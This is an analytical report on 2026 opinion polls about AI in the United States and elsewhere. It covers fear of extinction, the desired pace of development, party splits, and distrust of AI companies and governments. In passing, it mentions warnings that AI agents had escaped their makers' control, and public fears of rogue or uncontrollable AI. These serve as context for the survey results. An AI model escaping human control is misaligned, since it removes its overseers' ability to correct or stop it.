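The shares of optimists in Sweden (47%) and in Pew's American survey (16%) are not directly comparable. Pew's respondents gave one overall verdict, while the Swedish researchers inferred optimism from five separate forecasts. An American who expects cures for disease and no mass unemployment might still have told Pew that the effects would be equally good and bad. In both surveys, medicine stood out as an area where most people expected AI to help. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Swedish researchers cite one study that found people in Britain mainly anxious about AI, and another that found many people in a range of countries expect AI to transform society.

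### How much danger people see

Quinnipiac University polled US adults in September 2026, after a series of warnings about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. It found that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. In a Politico poll that Fortune reported, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

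Neither figure means that most Americans expect AI to kill everyone, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A homeowner may put the chance of a fire this year at one in several hundred and still buy insurance and worry when the neighbours light fireworks. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, roughly the median answer from AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Quinnipiac's wording also sets a low bar by asking about something that "could potentially" threaten survival.

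Politico's question comes closer to asking about likelihood, but respondents can interpret "moderate" differently. One may use it for a 2% chance, which would be a moderate risk for a surgical operation, and another for 40%. Many of the 63% may also think the risk is small, so the ten-point gap between 73% and 63% doesn't measure how many people are concerned but think the risk is small.

The Swedish question was stricter, since people had to say that AI *will* lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. About a third said so, which is a remarkable share for such a prediction, though roughly half the share of Americans who saw a moderate risk or were concerned. The surveys differ in country, date and outcome, since losing control of machines is not the same as human extinction. Still, one would expect a smaller share when people are asked for a prediction instead of a worry.

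Some people express the fear without estimating how likely it is. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was lost jobs (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I don't know where it's going to land." A pollster would have to record whether he was concerned about human survival, and perhaps how strongly, because any percentage chance he gave would not mean very much.

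In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Respondents who feared both had to pick one, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. But the answers do affect how to read the 73%, because Quinnipiac's survival question doesn't specify how AI might threaten humanity. Someone who imagines terrorists using AI to design a virus could be just as concerned as someone who imagines AI turning on its makers.

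A much larger survey had similar results. Anthropic had YouGov question 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. According to *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), respondents rated their worry about 20 possible harms. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%), with criminal use and mass surveillance close behind. Far fewer worried about AI acting on its own. When respondents picked their three greatest hopes from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

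Anthropic's commercial interest could have affected which harms made the list. The company sells AI while warning about its dangers, and might prefer that the public worry about criminals rather than its product. But Quinnipiac University's pollsters, who don't sell AI, found the same order when they asked about misuse and autonomous agents. The finding also matters for the later question of whether campaigners created the public's fear, because escape from human control, the danger most closely associated with effective altruists, is not the one most people name first.

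### The pace people want

In four polls, around six or seven in ten Americans said that AI is moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that six in ten registered voters held this view, while three in ten were content with the pace and 6% wanted it quicker. In Pew's February survey, 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". The figures in a YouGov (2026) poll in early May were 71% and 2%. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said too fast and 8% said too slow in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation.

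The AP-NORC and Pew figures for "too fast" are almost identical, but their other results differ. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 19% said the pace was about right. AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone, and 27% said about right. Most likely, people without a view tend to pick "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose. If so, "too fast" is the firmer opinion, since most people who chose it would have done so even if offered "not sure". A change in opinion between February and September could also explain the difference.

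People who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a slowdown, for example because China would not join in. Quinnipiac therefore gave respondents four statements about what US companies should do and asked which came closest to their view. Of the adults surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Less than a quarter chose one of the other two statements or had no opinion.

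The statement chosen by the 30% would end the halt once somebody can evaluate the systems, so they are not all in favour of a permanent ban. Respondents might disagree about whether that would take three months or thirty years. Still, 77% went beyond complaining about the speed of AI development and endorsed doing something about it. In the same survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. The question presents slower development as a drawback, but it isn't one for people who already want AI to slow down.

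The public is less united on competing with China than on keeping AI under human control. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should treat human control of AI as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with countries such as China. These answers don't show what people would choose if they believed that slowing down meant losing to those countries.

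### Party and age

Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between them may have grown during 2026. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents held that view. The five-point gap between the parties could easily be chance. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did, a 22-point gap that is too large to be easily explained by chance.

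The two polls alone don't prove that Republicans changed their minds, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random one, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States. If Republicans did change their minds, President Trump's position could explain it. By the autumn, leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had rejected one, saying it would give China an advantage. Voters often adopt the views of a president they support, especially on a subject that is new to them.

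In a Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats now doubt the US government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, reversing the earlier pattern. Overall, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. A Republican administration replaced a Democratic one between those surveys, so the reversal probably had more to do with who was in office than with AI.

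Other differences between the parties are matters of degree. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans feared losing work to AI. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with other countries. The two parties largely agreed on human control and protecting workers.

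The pattern by age is less clear. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. AP-NORC also found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. But in the Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. Young adults are no more enthusiastic than older adults about where AI is heading, but polls differ on whether they are more eager to slow it down.

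### Whether the fears are shallow

Sceptics can object that it is easy to tell a pollster that one is worried. If people seldom thought about AI between interviews, large majorities would be a poor guide to what they want from politicians. Eight in ten adults can call human control of AI very important and still vote entirely on the price of food. One way to test this is to ask voters how high a priority AI is compared with rent, health care and immigration, which questions about AI alone can't show.

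People could rank AI low among their concerns and still sincerely fear it. Someone whose rent has just gone up may put housing first and AI tenth, yet hold a firm view about AI. Rank measures urgency, and people reasonably treat this month's bills as more urgent than a danger they expect in the 2030s. A low rank would show that politicians can ignore the fear for now.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. That answer came from 22% of each party on AI, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. An issue can hardly decide many votes if so many voters see no difference between the candidates. Yet even on AI, the least divisive subject in the survey,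 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points.

Neither party has gained a clear advantage on AI since. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Voters who distrust both parties on AI have little reason to let it decide their vote, however worried they are. Local politics may be different, because each data centre is built in a particular place and goes through a planning hearing. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

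Americans' answers to polls about AI are steadier than shallow opinions would be. Between March and September 2026, despite the warnings about rogue agents, the share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55% to 53%. It should have risen if people were only repeating the latest headline. Their opinions are also consistent with each other. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. General negativity about technology could explain some of that consistency, but random guessing could not. The polls are good evidence that Americans' worry about AI is real and lasting, but much weaker evidence that it decides how they vote.

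## Distrust of AI companies and their leaders

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 3% of adults said they had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% said some, 29% said not so much, and 45% said none at all.

The 74% with little or no trust may have different doubts. Distrust of AI can be doubt about competence, honesty or whose interests are being served, since even a skilled and truthful company can profit from choices that are worse for its customers. The distrust can be aimed at an AI system's answers, the firms, their leaders or the governments that should regulate them.

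| | Competence | Honesty | Whose side they are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system's answers | The facts are wrong | A confident tone covers a guess | The answers favour whatever pays the company |
| AI companies | They can't control their models | They play down known dangers | They put profit before the public |
| Their leaders | They misjudge what their technology will do | They tell investors one thing and the public another | They want wealth or power for themselves |
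| Governments | Officials don't understand AI | They announce rules that they don't enforce | They protect the companies or their own party |

Independent tests might reassure someone who thinks a company is incompetent, but they would do little for someone who thinks it serves only its shareholders. Most polls don't separate these two doubts. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which Americans answered that November, is typical, because a low rating "in general" could express either one. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) is narrower and concerns whether AI companies can control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data, which is mostly a matter of competence.

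### Using AI without trusting it

In March 2026, 51% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. 49% trusted it only some of the time, and 27% hardly ever. At least 30% of adults had therefore used AI for research without thinking they could trust it most of the time.

Use of AI is growing faster than trust in it. In a 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 37% of respondents had used AI for research and 22% trusted its information at least most of the time. *The AI Trust Report*, from the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026 (Laughlin, 2026). The share using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

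Overall trust in AI can stay flat as more people use it, even if using AI doesn't make people distrust it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, about a quarter of those who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. For example, in a town of 100 adults, 40 might use AI in the first year. If 16 of them trust it, as do 6 of the 60 non-users, the total is 22. A year later, 60 people use AI. If 40% of users and 10% of non-users still trusted it, the total would rise to 28. If trust among users instead fell to 30%, the total would stay at 22.

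Something similar probably happened in the United States. Either new users are warier than the early users were, or the early users have lost some confidence. Polls that sample different people each time can't distinguish between these explanations.

People have good reasons to use a tool that they only partly trust. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, many of whom adjusted their trust to the task. One worried little about accuracy in AI-written stories but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. For people like these, trusting AI "only some of the time" is sensible. Others may use AI because it is convenient or their employer requires it.

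Higher stakes make people more cautious. In March, Quinnipiac asked people whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the 81% as a sign of distrust, but a patient who trusts the tool might still want a doctor to catch its mistakes. The 14% who wanted only the human are better evidence of distrust that persists even when the AI is more accurate.

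In February 2026, 35% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. That is well above Quinnipiac's 21%, but "a fair amount" is a lower standard than "most of the time".

### The companies and their leaders

In the 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. The fall ended two years of improvement, though trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell much more sharply, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Businesses that use AI can be banks or supermarkets, so both polls are only indirect evidence about firms such as OpenAI.

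Morning Consult came closer to separating people's doubts about AI companies themselves. On 6 May 2026 it asked 1,048 adults which statements about US AI companies they agreed with.

| Statement about US AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|
| They are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% |
| They are upfront about their products' limitations and risks | 13% |
| They sincerely want to limit the harm their products may do | 13% |
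| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |
| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% |
| They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| The people who run them are not trustworthy | 28% |

*Statements are paraphrased from Laughlin.*

In Morning Consult's survey, people gave the companies about twice as much credit for skill as for honesty or good intentions. But a company can be good at building a model without being able to control it well. The survey also came before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so doubts about competence may have grown since.

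Morning Consult's figures also suggest that many people have no firm view of the leaders. 12% called them credible and 28% called them untrustworthy, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Some of these people would probably say "not so much" if an interviewer asked how much they trusted executives they couldn't name. Uncertainty can't easily explain the 45% who told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all, because an unsure person would more naturally pick a milder answer.

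People who distrust the leaders of AI companies often question whose interests they serve. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Johnson (2026) writes that most US voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions "in society's best interests". This is close to the belief that the leaders don't represent the public, which pollsters have measured separately.

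Individual AI brands score much better on trust than the industry as a whole. Morning Consult regularly asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". According to Laughlin, in March and April 2026, 32% trusted OpenAI a lot or some, 23% trusted it not much or not at all, and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic the figures were 17%, 9% and 73%. Yet when Morning Consult asked in May whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, those who said no outnumbered those who said yes by 14 points. A brand name may remind people of a product they find useful, while "AI companies" may remind them of layoffs and billionaires. The brand question also lets people say they don't know, and most do for the less familiar firms.

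Richer people trust AI companies much more. Among adults with household incomes of $100,000 or more, the share who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 11 points larger than the share who didn't. Among those with incomes under $50,000, it was 22 points smaller. The gap would make sense if people's trust depended on whether they expected to gain from AI, but Morning Consult did not test that explanation.

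### Governments and parties

Many Americans also doubt the governments that would have to restrain these companies. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of adults trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. A much larger share, 67%, doubted the government's ability in Pew's February 2026 survey, perhaps because the surveys took place at different times or because people more readily express trust in their country than in its government.

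The president and the parties also get poor ratings. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, as Labow reports, and 67% disapproved. Ortutay and Sanders add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, while roughly three in ten in each party said neither was.

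Other polls put one party slightly ahead, but they differ on which. In April, registered voters told Fox News (2026) that the Democrats would handle AI better, by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Nearly all the voters in the Fox poll picked a party, but many probably had little trust in it, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could do a good job.

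Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments but is deeply worried about its effects on children. Trump's opposition to regulation frustrated her, but she did not expect the Democrats to do better. "Anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves," she said. She objects to politicians' motives, so giving Congress a better technical briefing would not address her objection.

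Distrust of government has not turned people against regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who called it very important. People can think a government is handling AI badly and still want it to do more, particularly if their complaint is that it has hardly tried. They may also prefer rules that leave less to politicians, which could partly explain why so many support independent safety standards.

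### Whether the distrust is specific to AI

Americans distrust many institutions, so low trust in AI companies might have little to do with AI. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that average confidence in 14 core institutions was 27% in June 2026, one point above the record low. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) gives the full results, from telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,001 adults.

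| Institution | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | Very little or none | Change in confidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | 67% | 5% | +2 points |
| Banks | 28% | 27% | +2 |
| The presidency | 27% | 55% | +1 |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 41% | −6 |
| Big business | 17% | 48% | +3 |
| Television news | 14% | 55% | 0 |
| Congress | 9% | 54% | +1 |

*The changes compare the June 2023 and June 2026 surveys. The margin of error for each survey's percentages is about 4 points.*

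Americans' confidence in large technology companies is not unusually low, but it has fallen unusually far since 2023. More Americans have confidence in them than in big business, and about twice as many have confidence in them as in Congress. Between 2020 and 2022, confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% to 26%, but confidence in most other institutions fell too. Since 2023, the year of Gallup's first survey after ChatGPT's release, confidence in technology companies has fallen six points, while confidence in most institutions has held steady. Of the 17 institutions Gallup asked about, only the medical system saw as large a drop.

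AI may therefore have contributed to the recent fall in confidence in technology companies. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41%, and no other institution had an increase that large. However, Gallup's question doesn't mention AI, and some of the people who lost confidence may have been thinking of social media or the companies' politics. Any explanation of the distrust of AI companies, including the claim that campaigners manufactured it, also has to take into account that Americans already had little confidence in large firms.

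Gallup's 41% for distrust of technology companies is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 74% for distrust of AI leaders, because the questions differed. In Gallup's poll, 38% chose "some" confidence, a lukewarm answer just above "very little". Quinnipiac offered "not so much" between "some" and "none at all", so lukewarm people could express distrust. It also asked about leaders, whom people may judge more harshly than companies.

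Morning Consult's survey allows a fairer comparison because it used the same question for every institution. Net trust to use AI responsibly was −7 points for banks, −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies, −22 for news organisations and −28 for the federal government. The four-point gap between AI companies and large technology companies could be due to chance, but the federal government clearly did worse than either. Americans also doubt sources of information other than AI. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies.

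AI brands are more distrusted than most consumer brands. Laughlin ranked 198 kinds of product and service by the average share of people aware of a brand who distrusted it. AI was the tenth most distrusted, at 25.5%. Tobacco ranked first, at 32.2%, and cryptocurrency was at 26.9%. Hard seltzers, a kind of alcoholic drink, were slightly above AI at 25.8%, so small differences in this ranking clearly don't measure how much power or danger people see in an industry.

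Party politics also affects trust. In Gallup's June survey, 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, but that by 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive. In between, a Republican administration took office and embraced the industry, so some Democrats may distrust the companies partly because the administration supports them. Partisanship can't be the whole explanation for distrust, since the Bentley-Gallup survey found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

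### Trust outside the United States

Surveys in the United States and Europe show that distrust of AI extends to the executives who promote it, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). Three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, reports Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. As in the United States, some other industries are less popular. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

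People's trust in a chatbot can be quite different from their trust in its maker. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) in 28 countries.

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | +80 |
| India | +73 |
| South Korea | +47 |
| Germany | +22 |
| Japan | +21 |
| United States | +18 |
| United Kingdom | +11 |
| Netherlands | +10 |
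| Canada | +3 |

*Selected from the 28 countries in Laughlin's report and rounded.*

In all 28 countries, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it. Net trust in the United Kingdom had risen by nearly five points in a year. Britons can therefore trust ChatGPT on balance while most of them dislike AI companies.

In Laughlin's comparison of trust in ChatGPT, Canada and Australia had the lowest scores, and they and the United States were the only countries where trust fell between April 2025 and April 2026. The figures only partly support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, because the Dutch and the Swedes trusted ChatGPT less than the British or the Americans did. Wealth fits the pattern somewhat better than language, since most of the trusting countries are poorer, though South Korea and Saudi Arabia are exceptions.

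Some of the difference between countries may have little to do with AI. People in some countries give more positive answers to survey questions on almost any subject, and online surveys in Nigeria or India tend to reach people who are younger and better educated than average. Trends in confidence in institutions also differ between countries. According to FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*, Gallup found that median confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks around the world was higher than 20 years earlier, while Americans' confidence in their own institutions is close to a record low.

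Trust can rise along with use, as it did in Japan. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each increased their share of users there by more than 15 percentage points, and Laughlin found that trust in both also rose.

China was not among the 28 countries. Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 people there through Tencent's survey platform in December 2025, but they were studying what trust in AI consists of, not how many Chinese people trust it. Their sample would be a poor basis for estimating that number, because respondents were 29 years old on average and two thirds had a degree.

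The researchers began with 14 statements about AI systems, including ones about competence, truthfulness and serving the user's interests. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The statements about truthfulness didn't form their own group. People who rated an AI system as competent also tended to rate it as truthful and, for the most part, as serving their interests. People may therefore distinguish between competence, honesty and whose interests are served more clearly when they judge companies than when they judge a chatbot.

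Lai and colleagues also found that people with higher trust scores used AI more often, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation in trust score. The survey can't show whether trust leads people to use AI or use leads them to trust it. Three of the score's ten statements say that the respondent *would* trust AI more if, for example, it gave its sources, so someone who strongly agrees with them may not trust AI much at present. When the researchers analysed the three parts of the score together, people who agreed more with these conditional statements used AI less.

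The interviewees usually directed their worries about privacy, copyright and responsibility at developers and platforms, and judged the AI system by what it could do. But one participant distrusted AI in general because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission, and a more accurate system would not have resolved that objection.

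## The belief that a few people decide AI's course

The belief that a small group steers AI goes further than distrust of AI companies, since people can distrust those companies without thinking they control AI's future. It combines four beliefs, and people can hold some of them without the others.

### Four separate beliefs

| Belief | What someone who holds it thinks |
|---|---|
| Concentration | A few companies or people make most of the important decisions about AI |
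| Non-representation | The people who make those decisions don't serve my interests |
| Coordination | They have agreed on an aim and are working towards it together |
| Concealment | They hide what they are doing from the public |

In a town with a single water company, residents who say that the company has a monopoly and charges too much would hold the first two beliefs. They may be wrong, but they are making an ordinary political judgment that they can check against the company's licence and prices. Other residents, who say that the company's directors and the mayor have agreed to keep pollution tests secret, would hold the last two beliefs as well. Their view resembles a conspiracy theory because it assumes a joint plan that the public can't see. It is also harder to disprove, since a successful cover-up would leave little evidence.

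A belief can resemble a conspiracy theory and still be true. Companies have secretly fixed prices, and courts have fined them for it. Coordination and concealment are also less sinister when they occur separately. For example, AI companies may openly fund a joint lobbying group, or one company may keep a bad test result to itself.

The claim that effective altruists orchestrated AI policy implies that they coordinated, and some versions add that they hid it. A poll can therefore find that most people resent a powerful few without showing that anyone believes this claim.

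### Whether AI's leaders represent the public

The clearest evidence on whether people feel represented comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked US adults in both April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI development "is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Respondents could answer yes, no, or that they didn't know enough to say.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
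|---|---|---|
| They represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| They do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |
| No answer | 4% | 3% |

The share who felt unrepresented rose by ten points, while the share who felt represented stayed the same. Among people with a view, the share who felt represented fell from about 12% (5 out of 42) to about 10% (5 out of 52), which could easily be due to chance or rounding.

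About nine points of the ten-point rise came from more people having a view, and about one came from views becoming more negative. If opinion among people with a view had stayed as it was in 2025, about 46% of all adults would have said in 2026 that AI's leaders didn't represent them, compared with the actual figure of 47%.

Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so the polls can't show which individuals made up their minds. More people were ready to judge who runs AI in 2026 than in 2025, but the share of adults who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not rise (47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026). It isn't unreasonable to judge who runs AI without knowing more about the technology, since voters judge health ministers without knowing much medicine.

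In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 64% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI felt unrepresented by its leaders, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Claiming more knowledge seems to go with having an opinion, not with having a more hostile one. In the first group, 27% said they didn't know enough to judge, compared with 69% in the second. Among people with a view, about 12% of the first group and 3% of the second felt represented, though the 3% figure rests on roughly 80 people.

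The difference between the parties is similar. Among Democrats, 54% felt unrepresented and 42% said they didn't know enough, compared with 35% and 56% of Republicans. Among those who had a view, about one in eight Republicans and one in fourteen Democrats felt represented. A Republican administration had embraced the AI industry by then, yet most Republicans with an opinion still didn't think the people leading AI represented them.

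Quinnipiac's question measures only whether people feel that AI's leaders represent their interests. Someone who thinks that thousands of companies lead AI, competing fiercely and in public, could truthfully answer that none of them does. The word "represent" also sets a high standard for a business. Few passengers would say that an airline represents their interests, even if they are happy with its flights. Quinnipiac didn't ask the same question about other industries, so its poll can't show whether people feel less represented by AI's leaders than by the leaders of airlines or banks.

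People also seem to view AI more favorably than they view its leaders. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about nine times the share who told Quinnipiac that AI's leaders represented them. Quinnipiac's "don't know enough" option explains part of the gap, and Rutgers used an opt-in sample. But even among Quinnipiac respondents who gave a view, only a tenth felt represented. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

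### The power of technology companies

Several polls come closer to measuring views on concentrated power, but groups that want to limit the power of large technology companies paid for two of the best known. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports on a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults in July 2026 for the Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 companies. Its founders and largest funders are the start-up investor Y Combinator, the email provider Proton, the coding platform Replit and the review site Yelp. Such firms could benefit if regulators restrained their biggest rivals. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* covers a Morning Consult survey of 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, commissioned the survey and released the results in January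 2026. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters a related question in July 2025.

| Poll | Finding | Belief it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association | 71% say large technology companies have too much power, and 2% say too little | Concentration, but not of AI in particular |
| Tech Oversight Project | 61% say large technology companies have too much influence in Washington | Concentration of political influence |
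| Tech Oversight Project | 49% say these companies benefit most from the Trump administration's AI policy, and 13% say families or workers do | Non-representation, by the government |
| Napolitan News Service | 59% say AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to its users | Concentration, though not necessarily in a few companies |

None of these questions measures coordination or concealment. "Too much power" also combines a factual belief with a judgment. A voter who thinks five companies control AI and are handling it well might say those companies have the right amount of power.

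A slanted question alone can't explain a gap as large as the association's 71% to 2%, and Napolitan's poll also leans that way. The sponsors' interests matter more in how they interpret the answers. The association's director concluded that the public doesn't want "the same handful of companies" to decide the future of AI. That goes further than an answer about large technology companies' power in general can support, though fewer than one in five respondents trusted those companies to manage AI. Nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses.

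The 49% figure has been reported as support for different beliefs. *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), a Tech Oversight Project press release, says in its summary that 49% believe Trump is "doing Big Tech's bidding on AI", but its list of findings says that 49% believe these companies benefit most when the administration makes AI policy. Axios reported that 49% thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda. The question was probably about who benefits, because both accounts describe the 13% who chose families or workers in those terms. Believing that a policy benefits a group most is different from believing that the president does its bidding, which comes close to alleging coordination. A voter can think that a tariff mainly benefits steelmakers without thinking that the president takes orders from them. Someone who read only the summary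 would think that half of voters held a belief they may never have been asked about.

Other polls ask who *should* decide AI's course rather than who does. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll of 1,502 registered voters was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed during his failed run for Congress in New York. Hardly anyone would choose billionaires over the public, so agreement was nearly guaranteed. When Fox News asked a less loaded question in December 2025, men and older voters preferred that Congress control AI development, while women and younger voters preferred that the technology industry monitor its own creations. Some people who object to Silicon Valley billionaires deciding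 AI's future may be content to leave it to "the tech industry", even though largely the same billionaires run that industry.

In Bores's poll, AI ranked last of 13 issues voters said they cared about. That fits the other evidence that few people vote based on their opinions about AI.

Resentment of wealthy people's political power also extends well beyond AI. Navigator Research interviewed about 1,000 registered voters in late April for *Influence on Politics* (2026). Asked about influence on politics in general, people were most concerned about billionaire chief executives, wealthy donors and large corporations. Someone with that view could conclude that billionaires have too much control over AI while knowing almost nothing about the technology.

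### Feeling in control of technology

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll that seems at first to contradict all this. Of the 1,002 registered voters surveyed, 79% felt that they controlled technology, while 20% felt that it controlled them. The result was the same nearly 30 years earlier, before smartphones or chatbots.

But the same voters saw technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, by 52% to 47%. In 2019, 35% had named technology companies and 58% the government. Since 79% of voters in 2026 felt in control of technology, at least 31% must have felt this way while also seeing technology companies as the greater threat.

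The two answers are compatible because one is about private life and the other is about the country. A person can switch off a phone, ignore a chatbot and feel entirely in charge, yet have no say in whether a company builds a more powerful model. The 79% figure is good evidence that most voters don't feel helpless in their everyday use of technology, but weak evidence of who they think steers AI.

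More people express unease when a question mentions AI and the decisions that affect them. In a survey of 1,690 people by the polling firm Verasight, 48% agreed that they worried about losing control over decisions that affect them because of AI, and 52% disagreed. The real gap between this result and Fox's 20% is probably smaller than it looks, because the statement is about a worry rather than present conditions, and some people tend to agree with any statement put to them.

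"Losing control" can also mean losing it to machines rather than to other people. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. That is an objection to AI making the decision, regardless of who owns it. Similarly, the eight in ten adults who told AP-NORC that human control of AI was extremely or very important may have been thinking of rogue machines. Complete control of AI by three chief executives would still be human control, even though it would confirm the worst fears about concentrated power.

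### What Americans say in their own words

Polls with fixed answers can't show whether people would have mentioned the power of a few companies unprompted. Open questions are better for that, though interviewers often introduce the subject without meaning to.

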